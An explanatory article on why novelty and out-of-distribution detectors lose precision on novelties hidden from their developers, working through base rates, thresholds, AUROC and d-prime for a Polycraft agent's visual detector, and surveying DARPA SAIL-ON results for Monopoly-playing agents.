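# Why novelty detectors lose precision on novelties their developers have not seen

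## What makes a novelty known or unknown to a detector?

In machine learning, a novelty is a feature of the environment that a system has not encountered before and cannot derive from what it knows. A novelty detector gives each case, such as an image or a card payment, a novelty score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Such algorithms already monitor card payments, logins and company networks (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020, *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*).

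Novelty detection goes by several names. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) groups it with anomaly detection, outlier detection, open-set recognition and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, because each starts from normal data and looks for cases outside it. OOD detection is the usual machine-learning name for spotting inputs that come from a different source than the training data. Researchers mostly treat "anomaly detection" and "novelty detection" as the same thing, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021).

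Developers usually have some example novelties when they build a detector, but they can't have all of them. The detector may therefore do well on the examples and worse on other novelties. In *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues (2024) tested a visual detector first on novelties they knew about and then on ones that an outside team had kept from them. Its precision, the share of alarms that were correct, fell from 95% to 85%. Explaining such a drop first requires knowing what a detector does with an example novelty.

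### Score, threshold, alarm

Goel and colleagues' agent acts in Polycraft, a modified version of the video game Minecraft, where it has to gather wood, rubber and other materials to make a pogo stick. In *NovelCraft*, Feeney, Schneider and colleagues (2022) recorded hundreds of episodes of a similar task, and in some they inserted blocks that the ordinary game never contains, such as TNT or a jukebox. Suppose the agent walks round a tree and a jukebox comes into its camera's view.

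The visual detector is an autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses each 32-by-32-pixel patch of the picture into a code of 100 numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the patch from that code. Training uses only pictures of the normal world and adjusts both networks to make the rebuilt patches match the originals as closely as possible. A patch's novelty score is its reconstruction error, the distance between the patch and its rebuilt copy. The networks rebuild trees and crafting tables with little error, but they should rebuild a jukebox badly because they never had to compress one in training. An episode's score is the highest score of any patch in it, and the detector raises an alarm if that score exceeds a threshold τ.

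Training on normal pictures does not set the threshold τ, so developers must choose it separately. With a higher τ, the detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more jukeboxes. Goel and colleagues chose τ using labelled examples of both normal and novel episodes, so their detector depended partly on example novelties even though its networks had learnt from normal data alone. For another component, which watches how other characters in the game behave, the same team set the threshold without example novelties, using normal data that they had held back from training.

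### From counts to precision

Four counts are enough to define the usual measures. The numbers here are invented, except for the share of frames that are novel. That share is a quarter, which is roughly what Feeney and colleagues give for a typical episode with a novelty.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel frames | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| Normal frames | 75 | 675 | 750 |
| Total | 275 | 725 | 1,000 |

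The true-positive rate T, also called recall, is the share of novel cases that raise an alarm, here 200 of 250, or 80%. The false-positive rate F is the share of normal cases that raise an alarm, here 75 of 750, or 10%. Some papers instead give the true-negative rate, which is one minus F. The base rate b is the share of all cases that are novel, here 25%. Precision is the share of alarms raised by novel cases, here 200 of 275, or about 73%.

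Precision follows from the other three. Among N cases, bN are novel and (1 − b)N are normal. The novel ones produce bNT alarms and the normal ones (1 − b)NF. Divide the right alarms by all alarms and N cancels:

precision = bT / (bT + (1 − b)F)

Sameni (2025), in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*, derives the same result from Bayes' rule and also writes it another way:

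precision = 1 / (1 + ((1 − b)/b) × (F/T))

The second form is more useful for finding out why precision fell. Either normal cases have become more common relative to novel ones, or F has grown relative to T. T falls when novelties are harder to detect. F rises when normal cases become harder to recognize, which lowers precision even if every novelty is as easy to catch as before.

A lower base rate alone can greatly reduce precision. If T stays at 80% and F at 10%, but only one frame in a hundred is novel, precision drops from 73% to about 7%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued for this reason that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for systems that look for break-ins on computer networks, where real attacks are rare.

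Many papers report none of these figures and give the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots T against F for every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a random novel case scores above a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Sameni shows that the base rate does not affect the AUROC, so precision can collapse while the AUROC stays the same. A detector with a higher AUROC can also do worse at a particular threshold. In the image tests of Feeney and colleagues, a method called NDCC had the best AUROC, 74.5%, against 68.9% for an autoencoder. But when they set each threshold to catch 95% of the novel frames, the autoencoder left 22% of normal frames unflagged and NDCC only 9%. With thresholds set for 80% precision, every method caught less than 3% of the novel frames.

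### How developers come to know a novelty

A novelty is known if the developers knew its content while they designed, trained or tuned the detector. How much this knowledge helps the detector varies considerably.

Training is the most direct way a novelty becomes known to a detector. In a practice called outlier exposure, developers add example outliers to the training data and teach the model to treat them as foreign. If the examples include jukeboxes, the model can learn what a jukebox looks like, so its success at detecting another jukebox is little evidence that it can detect TNT.

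Using example novelties only to choose a threshold or another constant gives the detector much less information about them, often a single number. Feeney and colleagues set aside five kinds of inserted object for this purpose and kept all the remaining novel classes for the test. They argue that developers often have a few examples in practice and would be foolish to waste them. The similarity between the tuning examples and the test examples matters a good deal. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) distinguishes "target tuned" constants, which are fitted on half of the dataset used to score the detector, from "validation tuned" constants, which researchers choose on one designated OOD dataset before reporting results on all the others. Both methods use example novelties, but only target tuning uses examples from the dataset on which the detector is tested.

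Finally, a novelty that never enters the data can still shape the design, because the designers know about it. Goel and colleagues kept a second, simpler game world in which they invented novelties that their agent could not handle and then improved the algorithms until it could, which no training file would show. For the main evaluation in Polycraft, they had 288 novelties, of which 216 were known during development. A separate team concealed the rest to "avoid any subconscious biases". This kind of help seems the hardest to measure, because it affects choices (how big the patches are, whether to score the average patch or the worst one) that could have been made for other reasons.

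### Unseen by the model, hidden from the developers

Developers may know about a novelty that the model never trained on, and the model may have trained on a novelty that the developers did not know about.

Goel and colleagues first tested their model on novelties made up of 51 types of inserted object. None of the novel pictures had been in the training set, but the team had the list of types while it was designing the model, so it calls this a "known-novelty" evaluation.

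The reverse can happen with large pretrained models. CLIP, a widely used model that links images to text, was trained on hundreds of millions of image–caption pairs. Even if an outside team kept a jukebox hidden from the developers, the pretraining data might have included many jukeboxes. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) calls this information leakage and describes two ways it can distort a test. The model may use what it learnt in pretraining to assign a novel image to a normal category, or a method may recognise the novel object when it was meant to infer that something was wrong. The survey recommends testing on specialised images, such as pathology slides and satellite images.

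Leakage can also happen on a smaller scale, and it doesn't always raise a detector's score. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examines a benchmark setting, Tobacco, in which a class labelled as novel had in fact been among the normal data used to fit the detector. A classifier with access to the labels separated that class from the others perfectly in all five runs, because the model had learnt it. The detectors, which work without labels, ranked it as normal, and the best of them had an AUROC below 0.65. On newsgroup posts about Macintosh hardware, a class that was truly new but difficult, the detectors were also near chance, between 0.51 and 0.60, but the classifier with labels reached only 0.88. The detectors' AUROC alone would not have distinguished the leaked class from the difficult one.

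An unknown novelty can also become known over time. *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues, 2020) indexes every set of known and unknown classes by time for this reason, and splits each set into a seen and an unseen part. In Goel and colleagues' architecture, the next jukebox is no longer novel once the agent has stored a description of the first in its knowledge base.

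### Novel to whom?

That last point depends on Goel and colleagues' view that novelty is a relation between an environment and an agent. For example, a mass spectrometer may be novel to a patient but familiar to the doctor who uses it. Formally, an aspect of the environment is novel to an agent if the agent cannot derive a representation of it from its knowledge, which includes explicit facts and rules as well as the weights of its neural networks.

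In *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023) object that defining novelty by an agent's experience makes fair tests impossible, because two agents face the "same" novelty only if their experience is identical, which it almost never is. They prefer to define novelty as a difference between two environments, regardless of who is acting in them. The objection matters for ranking systems, and DARPA's SAIL-ON programme, which funded much of this work, had many systems to compare. It matters less for explaining why a particular detector failed, because that explanation depends on the detector's history. A definition that leaves out history would also count a jukebox as equally novel for CLIP and for an autoencoder that had only processed trees.

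Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, offer a way to keep both sides in view. They separate three places where novelty can occur:

- **World novelty.** The state of the world differs from every state in the agent's past by more than a set threshold, on a measure of dissimilarity suited to the task. Only an oracle with full access to the world can determine this.
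- **Observation novelty.** The same comparison, with its own measure and threshold, applied to what gets through the agent's sensors.
- **Agent novelty.** The agent cannot match the observation to any of its internal states, or it matches it to a state reserved for novel input.

The scheme is most useful for the way it combines novelty in the world, in the observation and to the agent. A jukebox behind a wall is an "imperceptible" novelty because it is new in the world but absent from the image. If the jukebox is in plain view and the agent raises no alarm, it is an "ignored" novelty. A transmission glitch that garbles the image of a familiar forest produces a "faux" novelty, because nothing in the world has changed. A novelty is "unanimous" when it is new in the world, in the observation and to the agent.

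Alarms at faux novelties add to F in the formula, while ignored novelties reduce T. Imperceptible novelties also reduce T if the test counts them, even though no detector working from the camera could have detected them. Feeney and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring only those images from modified episodes in which the unusual object fills at least 1% of the pixels.

Boult and colleagues also distinguish novelty from harm. They used CartPole, a standard task in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Reasonable changes to gravity or to the strength of the push did not affect the performance of an agent that still assumed the old values, but a steady sideways force on the cart did. A detector that does not report the change in gravity has therefore missed a novelty, but one that does not affect the agent's performance.

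### Outliers and drift

Detectors can give high scores to anomalies and outliers as well as novelties. Ruff and colleagues explain the differences with cats. If cats are the normal data, a dog is an anomaly because it comes from a different source. A cat of a rare breed, such as the LaPerm, is an outlier, an unlikely member of the same population. A new breed of cat is a novelty because the population has changed and the model needs an update. They add that the methods for finding all three are essentially the same, since each looks for cases in a region where normal data are scarce. A detector therefore cannot readily tell a rare normal case from a new one, and each outlier that passes the threshold lowers its precision.

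Researchers also partly decide what counts as normal. In NovelCraft, fences, anvils, sand and coal blocks all count as normal, though the researchers had inserted them into the game as they had the jukebox. They chose these classes because they had plenty of pictures of them. Flagging a jukebox is therefore correct, and flagging an anvil is a false alarm, only because the training set includes anvils but not jukeboxes.

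Drift is a change over time in the distribution that generates the data. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines a drift by its start and end points. An abrupt drift starts and ends at the same point. In a gradual drift, the old and new conditions coexist while the new one slowly takes over. In an incremental drift, a single condition keeps evolving. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) uses a separate term, concept evolution, for the arrival of new classes, and counts a class as novel if no classifier in the model was trained on it beforehand.

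The border between new classes and drift is not sharp. A new class changes the overall distribution of inputs, so it can be regarded as a special case of drift. *Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition* (Komorniczak, 2026) takes this view. Conversely, Boult and colleagues argue that if a description of the world includes how often things occur, a change in those frequencies can be a world novelty even without a new object. The distinction still matters a great deal for precision. If the game's forests grow darker over some weeks, the autoencoder reconstructs the dark trees less well, its scores gradually increase, and F rises even though no jukebox has appeared.

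To handle both drift and novelty, Komorniczak runs two autoencoders that start out identical. The first detects drift by comparing 30 past reconstruction errors from the recent past with 30 from the current batch. It makes 15 such comparisons, and if more than 30% show a significant rise, it signals drift and retrains on the new data. The second keeps a record of the original known classes and stays frozen until someone confirms that a novelty has become normal. With only one autoencoder, the developer would have to choose between retraining on drifted data, at the risk of absorbing any novelties in it, and leaving the model unchanged, which would cause false alarms on known classes that have drifted.

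## How much of a measured drop in precision came from the new novelties?

The precision of Goel and colleagues' visual detector fell from 95% with known novelties to 85% with hidden ones, mainly because the second test had a smaller proportion of novel episodes. According to the published rates, the detector caught a larger share of the hidden novelties than of the known ones.

### The two rounds of the test

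Both rounds used the same autoencoder, which the team had trained on normal pictures from NovelCraft. This dataset, by Feeney and colleagues, pairs the agent's camera picture at every step with a text record of the game world. NovelCraft's *Project Overview* proposes using the data to detect novelties in either the pictures or the text, and to group similar new objects.

The agent that made the recordings used only the text, not the pictures, so it made no effort to aim its camera at new objects. As a result, many of them appear only briefly, far away or half hidden. Ten episodes with a jukebox yielded just 54 pictures in which the jukebox filled at least 1% of the pixels, or about five of the roughly 50 pictures an episode usually has. By contrast, the 80 episodes with fences yielded 3,581 such pictures, about 45 per episode.

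The detector scores an episode by its worst patch. Goel and colleagues crop out the strip at the bottom of each picture that shows the player's items, which leaves room for 56 full patches. An episode of 50 pictures therefore has about 2,800 patches, and any one of them can trigger an alarm.

They describe using NovelCraft's test split for the known round, with 440 novel episodes and 21 normal ones. They used those same episodes to choose one threshold that caught 95% of the novel episodes and a stricter one that gave 95% precision.

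A team outside the group that developed the agent designed the novelties for the unknown round. According to Tufts University's *AI capable of handling the unexpected*, Eric Kildebeck and Stephen Goss of the University of Texas at Dallas performed the evaluation, and both are also authors of the paper. The novelties were still concealed from the agent's developers, but the test was less independent than one by people with no stake in the result.

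The unknown round had 1,500 episodes, split into 30 tournaments of 50. Each of nine visual novelties appeared in three tournaments, and the other three had no novelty. Tournaments with a novelty began with normal episodes, about 15 on average, and all the remaining episodes contained that novelty. The developers kept the threshold that had given 95% precision in the known round.

| Test set | Threshold chosen on the known set for | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | True-negative rate | Precision |
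|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 95% true-positive rate | 95.0% | 68.7% | 31.3% | 88.7% |
| Known | 95% precision | 66.5% | 19.4% | 80.6% | 95.0% |
| Unknown | 95% precision | 84.9% | 29.5% | 70.5% | 85.1% |

The team got the 95.0% by adjusting the threshold until precision on the known episodes reached that figure, so precision might have been a little lower even on new episodes of the same kind. NovelCraft has a separate validation split with five other kinds of inserted object. If the team had set the threshold on that split, the known round would also have measured precision on episodes not used to set the threshold, and some of the drop might have appeared before anyone introduced a hidden novelty.

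### The mix of novel and normal episodes

The rates in Goel and colleagues' table are enough to break the drop down by cause. They did not do this calculation, and the resulting base rates, separation figures and shares of the drop do not appear in their paper.

With b for the base rate, T for the true-positive rate and F for the false-positive rate, the earlier formula for precision gives the ratio of right alarms to false ones:

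precision / (1 − precision) = (b / (1 − b)) × (T / F)

On the known set, 95% precision means 19 correct alarms for every false one. T/F is 66.5/19.4, or 3.43. Dividing 19 by 3.43 gives 5.54 novel episodes for every normal one, so the base rate of novel episodes is 84.7%. Changing the threshold doesn't change which episodes are in the test, so the more lenient threshold should give the same base rate, and its rates give 85.0%.

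The same steps give a base rate of 66.5% on the unknown set, which fits the design of the tournaments reasonably well. If the 27 tournaments with a novelty each began with 15 normal episodes, 63% of all 1,500 episodes would be novel. The paper elsewhere describes Polycraft tournaments as switching after 5 to 20 episodes. At the midpoint of that range, 12.5, the share would be 67.5%.

About 85% of the episodes were novel in the known round, but only about two-thirds were in the unknown round. If the detector had kept its detection and false-alarm rates from the unknown set but faced the known set's share of novel episodes, its precision would have been 94.1%, less than one point below the original 95.0%. The smaller share of novel episodes explains the other 9.0 points of the 9.9-point drop.

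Doing the swap the other way round attributes a slightly smaller share of the drop to the base rate. With its known-set rates and the unknown set's base rate, the detector would have had 87.2% precision, a fall of 7.8 points. The two answers differ because precision doesn't change linearly with the base rate. The ratio of correct to false alarms avoids this ambiguity. It fell from 19 to 5.7, a factor of 3.3. The base rate contributed a factor of 2.8, and the detector's own rates a factor of 1.2.

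When most episodes are novel, precision stays high unless the detector is very bad. With the base rate and F held at their known-set values, T would have had to fall from 66.5% to 20% for harder novelties to explain the whole drop. With the base rate and T held there instead, F would have had to rise from 19.4% to 65% for false alarms to explain it.

A detector that raised an alarm on every episode would have a precision equal to the base rate, which was 85% in the known round and 66.5% in the unknown round. At the more lenient threshold, the 88.7% precision in the known round was less than four points above the base rate. At the stricter threshold, the autoencoder's precision was about 10 points above the base rate in the known round and almost 19 points above it in the unknown round.

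In their picture-by-picture tests, Feeney and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the base rate. Their filtered test split has 3,530 novel pictures and 890 normal ones, so a detector that raised an alarm on every picture would be right 80% of the time. They therefore weighted the results as if a quarter of the pictures were novel. If both rounds of the vision test had used the same base rate, from either set, precision would have fallen by only one or two points.

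### Separation and threshold

The remaining change is in the detector's rates. T rose from 66.5% to 84.9%, which raises precision, and F rose from 19.4% to 29.5%, which lowers it. A more lenient threshold raises both rates, so it could explain both increases on its own. But the scores may also have become better or worse at distinguishing novel episodes from normal ones.

A standard way to tell these apart is to suppose that the scores of normal episodes follow a bell curve, and that the scores of novel episodes follow another with the same spread but a higher average. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"):

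d′ = z(T) + z(1 − F)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. On the known set, d′ is 0.43 + 0.86 = 1.29. On the unknown set, it is 1.03 + 0.54 = 1.57. The detector therefore separated novel episodes from normal ones better on the unknown set than on the known set.

In these sums, the threshold was 0.86 standard deviations above the average normal episode in the known round, but only 0.54 above it in the unknown round. The threshold had not changed, but normal episodes scored higher, which made it more lenient. The average novel episode also scored higher, rising from 0.43 to 1.03 standard deviations above the threshold.

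Applying the changes one after another gives the following path from 95.0% to 85.1%:

| | Base rate | T | F | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known set, as measured | 84.7% | 66.5% | 19.4% | 95.0% |
| Change the base rate | 66.5% | 66.5% | 19.4% | 87.2% |
| Make the threshold more lenient | 66.5% | 77.3% | 29.5% | 83.9% |
| Improve the separation (unknown set, as measured) | 66.5% | 84.9% | 29.5% | 85.1% |

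In this order, the change in base rate lowers precision by 7.8 points and the lenient threshold lowers it by 3.3, while the better separation raises it by 1.2. If the base rate changes last, it lowers precision by 9.0 points and the threshold lowers it by only 1.4, while the better separation still raises it slightly.

The equal-spread assumption is only roughly right. If it held exactly, d′ would be the same at every threshold, but at the threshold that caught 95% of known novelties it is 1.16 rather than 1.29. A curve through both known-set results requires the novel scores to be about 11% more spread out than the normal ones. At a false-positive rate of 29.5%, that curve gives a true-positive rate of 76%. The unknown set's 84.9% is still well above this, so the improvement does not depend on assuming equal spread.

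A stricter threshold could probably have restored 95% precision in the unknown round, but the detector would then have missed more than half of the novel episodes. With two-thirds of the episodes novel, T would have to be about 9.6 times F. Under the equal-spread assumption, reaching that ratio would lower the true-positive rate to 46%. With the weaker separation of the known set, the detector would catch only 27% of novel episodes.

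The same assumption suggests that the AUROC would have risen from about 82% to about 87% between the rounds. The detector would therefore have seemed to do better on hidden novelties if judged only by AUROC, and worse if judged only by precision.

### What was in the known set?

The description of the known round does not match its results. With 440 novel and 21 normal episodes, the base rate would be 95%, and a detector with the reported T and F would have a precision of nearly 99%. A true-negative rate of 80.6% is also impossible with 21 normal episodes, since 17 of 21 is 81.0% and 16 of 21 is 76.2%. The 31.3% at the more lenient threshold is impossible for the same reason. The paper's appendix does not give episode counts for this test.

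The smallest number of normal episodes that can give both true-negative rates is 67, of which the detector would have left 54 unflagged at one threshold and 21 at the other. With a base rate of 85%, that implies 370 to 380 novel episodes. The 95% precision would then reflect only 13 false alarms, and four more would have lowered it to about 93.6%. Neither the normal nor the novel count matches the description, so the published rates may come from a different selection of episodes.

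The number of novelties has a similar problem. Goel and colleagues refer to 51 types of object in the known round, but 51 is the total in NovelCraft's library of inserted objects. Three of those count as normal and five belong to the validation split, which leaves 43 novel types for the test.

This leaves some doubt about which known novelties the comparison involves, but it does not change the estimated base rates, which depend only on the published rates.

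Another, less important discrepancy is in the rise in the true-positive rate. The text gives it as 14.4 percentage points, but the table's figures, 66.5% and 84.9%, are 18.4 points apart. A mistyped digit is the most likely cause, since the text and table agree on the 10.1-point fall in the true-negative rate. If the text were right and the unknown set's true-positive rate were 80.9%, d′ would still have risen, to 1.41, and precision at the known set's base rate would be 93.8% instead of 94.1%.

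### The team's two explanations

Goel and colleagues give two different explanations for the lower precision. In the caption of their results table, they attribute it to a mismatch between the novelties in the two rounds. In the text, they suggest that the unknown novelties were easier to detect than object novelties, and that the unknown set had more normal episodes of a kind rare in their validation data. They do not mention the proportion of novel episodes in either explanation.

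The caption is hard to defend. With the mix of episodes fixed, what a novelty looks like can affect precision only through T, because F depends on normal episodes alone. T went up, which on its own would have raised precision from 95% to 96%. The known novelties also helped set the threshold, but their mismatch with the unknown ones does not explain the drop either. If the known novelties had been as easy to detect as the unknown ones, the team could have reached 95% precision with a more lenient threshold, which would have produced even more false alarms in the unknown round.

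The explanation in the text fits better, because higher scores on normal episodes would explain the rise in F and part of the rise in T. Most of an episode with a novelty is still ordinary scenery. If that scenery is unfamiliar to the detector, it can push the episode over the threshold even when the detector reconstructs the new object well. In the bell-curve calculation, the more lenient threshold alone raises T from 66.5% to 77.3%, which is about 11 of the 18 points. That leaves 7 or 8 points for novelties that were easier to detect.

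Even those few points were measured on only nine novelties. Each supplies about a ninth of the novel episodes, so T would fall by about 11 points if the detector always missed one that it had always caught. A different choice of nine could easily have removed the improvement.

Novelties such as fences and jukeboxes can take up very different amounts of the screen, but size affects detection less regularly than one would expect. Feeney and colleagues plotted the scores of another detector, NDCC, against the share of novel pixels. Pictures that the novelty almost filled were clearly easier for NDCC, but the share made little difference between 1% and 40%.

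### Why normal episodes might score higher

Taking the maximum over an episode makes the detector very sensitive to rare patches. If each of the 2,800 patches in a normal episode independently had the same small chance of passing the threshold, a false-positive rate of 19.4% would mean that about one normal patch in 13,000 passes, and a rate of 29.5% would mean about one in 8,000. Real patches aren't independent, since successive pictures overlap, but a change too small to notice in the average reconstruction error could clearly add ten points to F.

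Longer episodes would have the same effect even if the scenery had not changed. In the same simplified model, lengthening episodes from 50 pictures to about 81 raises F from 19.4% to 29.5%. Goel and colleagues do not compare episode lengths between the two rounds. They suggest that future work could try more sophisticated ways of combining scores across pictures.

Additional normal training data can help a detector handle unfamiliar scenery. Feeney and colleagues later added 125,636 pictures of the standard game to a training set of about 7,000. With the threshold set to catch 95% of novel pictures, the patch autoencoder's false-positive rate fell from 90% to 78%, which is still far too high for the detector to be usable at that threshold.

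It is also possible that the normal episodes hardly changed. If the known round had 67 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true-negative rate runs from about 70% to 88%, and the unknown set's 70.5% is just inside it. Once sampling error in the unknown set's roughly 500 normal episodes is also included, the 10-point difference is 1.9 standard errors, slightly below the usual cut-off for statistical significance. If the known round had only 21 normal episodes, the evidence for a change would be weaker still. The change in base rate is more certain because it comes from the make-up of the two test sets, not from how the detector happened to score them.

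The existing tournaments could settle some of this, since three of them contained no novelty and so provide 150 episodes of the ordinary game. The false-positive rate in each tournament would show whether the extra alarms were widespread or came from a few unusual worlds, and examining the patches that triggered them would show what the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. The answer matters for any method of setting a threshold, including those that use only normal data, because they also depend on later normal cases resembling earlier ones.

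### Precision when novelty is rare

Both rounds contained far more novelty than many deployed systems would meet. Here are the detector's measured rates applied to other base rates:

| Share of episodes that are novel | Precision with known-set rates | Precision with unknown-set rates |
|---|---|---|
| 84.7% (known set) | 95.0% | 94.1% |
| 66.5% (unknown set) | 87.2% | 85.1% |
| 50% | 77.4% | 74.2% |
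| 25% | 53.3% | 49.0% |
| 10% | 27.6% | 24.2% |
| 1% | 3.3% | 2.8% |

If one episode in a hundred were novel, then 10,000 episodes would include 100 novel ones, and the detector would catch 85 of them. It would also raise about 2,920 alarms on the 9,900 normal episodes, so only around 3% of its alarms would be correct. The precision gap between known and unknown novelties, 10 points in the published comparison, would shrink to half a point. To reach 95% precision at this base rate while catching 84.9% of novel episodes, the detector could raise a false alarm on only one in about 2,200 normal episodes, whereas it raised one on every three or four.

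False alarms can also make the agent stop to explore something ordinary. At the unknown set's rate, 15 normal episodes would produce between four and five false alarms before any novelty appeared, and in tests of the whole agent a single early alarm is enough to spoil a trial. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the visual detector's false-positive rate is relatively high and call for methods that control it better.

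### Choosing a detector for few false alarms

The earlier comparison of NDCC with an autoencoder showed that the detector with the best AUROC is not always the best at a given threshold. The picture-by-picture tests of Feeney and colleagues show how much the order can change when false alarms matter most. They compared the patch autoencoder, which here averages the error over a picture's patches, with four other methods. NDCC trains a classifier on the normal classes and scores a picture by its distance from the nearest class. ODIN and the deep ensemble both rely on how confident a classifier is, and the ensemble averages five classifiers. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the normal data. These are the results after training on the original, smaller set of normal pictures:

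| Method | AUROC | True-negative rate when T is 95% | True-positive rate when precision is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDCC | 80.6% | 47.3% | 2.8% |
| ODIN | 65.5% | 40.6% | 0.1% |
| Deep ensemble | 58.9% | 0.0% | 5.9% |
| One-class support vector machine | 57.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Autoencoder (patches) | 57.5% | 9.7% | 5.4% |

NDCC is far ahead on AUROC and when the aim is to miss as few novelties as possible. But when the aim is 80% precision, the deep ensemble and the autoencoder catch about twice as many novel pictures as NDCC, even though their AUROC is not far above chance.

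The reversal happens because the AUROC averages over every threshold, including many that nobody would use. With a quarter of the pictures novel, 80% precision requires T to be 12 times F. The autoencoder reaches that ratio at a false-positive rate of only 0.45%. NDCC's high AUROC comes mostly from its performance when F is above about 30%. When F is below 5%, the autoencoder and the deep ensemble do better than NDCC.

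The extra normal pictures had a similarly uneven effect, raising the autoencoder's AUROC from 57.5% to 68.9% but lowering the share of novel pictures it caught at 80% precision from 5.4% to 2.7%.

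## How have open-world agents scored on novelties hidden from their developers?

In published tests on hidden novelties, agents have correctly detected from 3% to 100% of them, and one agent scored between 17% and 94% depending on the kind of novelty. Most of these results come from SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. SAIL-ON tests score a whole run of episodes, so an agent must raise no alarm while the world is normal and then raise one after it changes.

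### How SAIL-ON hid its novelties

In SAIL-ON, the teams that invented the novelties were separate from the teams that built the agents. Kejriwal and Thomas (2025), in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, describe how this worked for Monopoly, for which they built a simulator called GNOME. The programme settled on a set of novelty categories. An attribute novelty changes a property of something familiar. For example, if Boardwalk turns from blue to lime-green, a player can build on it without first owning Park Place. A class novelty adds a new kind of thing, such as a building that is neither a house nor a hotel. A representation novelty changes how the game is presented, for instance by scrambling the order of the squares. Developers could practise with a public generator of example novelties, but the evaluators did not release the generator for the real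 test, which had 45 to 50 novelties.

In each trial, the agent plays a series of games. The first few are ordinary, and every game after that contains the same novelty. The agent isn't told when the novelty begins. It has to signal when it is confident that something has changed, and it can't go offline to retrain. Some novelties are obvious at once, but an agent can detect a loaded die only from the statistics of many rolls.

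Between evaluations, the Monopoly team released small sets of hidden novelties so that developers could improve their agents before facing the rest. The rest stayed secret, but they came from the same designers and categories, so each release probably gave developers a better idea of what to expect. Kejriwal and Thomas also trusted developers not to exploit accidental clues in the software.

Goel and colleagues developed their Polycraft agent in three phases, each with its own categories of novelty. During each phase, the developers knew a few novelties from each of its categories, and the evaluators revealed the rest when the phase ended. By the time of the published test, only novelties from the third phase were still hidden.

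### Scoring a trial

Pinto, Renz and colleagues argue in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems* that ordinary precision and recall suit such trials badly. Suppose a trial has 5 normal episodes followed by 45 novel ones, and an agent raises an alarm in all 50. Its recall is 100% and its precision is 90%, although it has not detected the change. With 20 normal episodes and 30 novel ones, the same agent has a precision of 60%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates, corrects for the mix of episodes but gives 50% both to an agent that always raises an alarm and to one that never does. None of these measures accounts for how quickly the agent noticed the change.

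Pinto and colleagues therefore count correctly detected trials, which have at least one alarm after the novelty begins and none before it. They treat one early false alarm the same as ten, because an agent that has wrongly announced a change cannot know how many normal episodes are still to come. They also measure the average delay before the first alarm in correctly detected trials and the share of trials with an early false alarm. The remaining trials, which have no alarms, are misses.

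An agent's expected scores on these measures depend on the number of normal episodes, because each one is another chance for a false alarm to spoil the trial. Pinto and colleagues describe the measures as independent of that number, but this is true only of the formulas. The measures also count any alarm after the change as correct, even if something ordinary set it off.

### Three results from Monopoly

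The Monopoly agent in Peng, Balloch and Riedl's *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (2021) keeps one graph of facts about the board, such as the price of Baltic Avenue, and another of rules that link each action to its result. It raises an alarm when the game contradicts either graph. A team at the University of Southern California tested it on altered versions of the game, and the developers knew only that any rule or feature of the board might change. The agent detected 73.8% of the novelties, each in a single step, and raised no false alarms.

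Peng and colleagues give only this percentage, not the number of novelties. The evaluators kept the missed novelties secret because testing was still going on. Missing a novelty did not always lower the agent's win rate, so some of the missed novelties may have made no difference to its play.

Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, report results by category and difficulty. Their agent compares the game with its expectations about rents, prices and dice. It can read some values directly from the game's state, but it has to infer others from what happens when it acts, for example when it sells a property. The scores of the best competing agent are in brackets:

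| Category | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | 40% (20%) | 47% (20%) | 48% (24%) |
| Attribute | 90% (80%) | 90% (90%) | 75% (20%) |
| Representation | 52% (3%) | 32% (13%) | 32% (20%) |

These figures are the percentages of trials with a correct detection and no earlier false alarm. The other 68% of trials with hard representation novelties could therefore be misses, false alarms or a mix.

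*Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reports the highest scores. Its agent uses the rules to predict the next state of the game and compares the prediction with what it observes. For example, a player with $500 who pays the $50 fine to leave jail should have $450. If the player has $477 instead, the agent can detect a change and work out that the fine is now $23. Evaluators who knew nothing about the agent's design tested it on more than 60 hidden novelties in at least 600 trials of 100 games each. It detected the novelty in every trial for eight of the nine combinations of category and difficulty, and in 80% of trials for the ninth, with no false alarms.

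These figures are not a sound basis for ranking the three agents, because the tests differed. Thai and colleagues tested changes to actions, interactions and relations, while Gopalakrishnan and colleagues tested classes, attributes and representations. Peng and colleagues report a share of novelties, and the other two teams report shares of trials. The tests were also run at different stages of a programme that released some of its novelties along the way. Several people worked on both the 2021 agent of Gopalakrishnan and colleagues and the 2023 agent of Thai and colleagues, so the later agent may well have been better, but we can't separate any improvement from the change of test using the published scores. The comparison with the competitor in the table is sounder, because both agents took part in the same evaluation.

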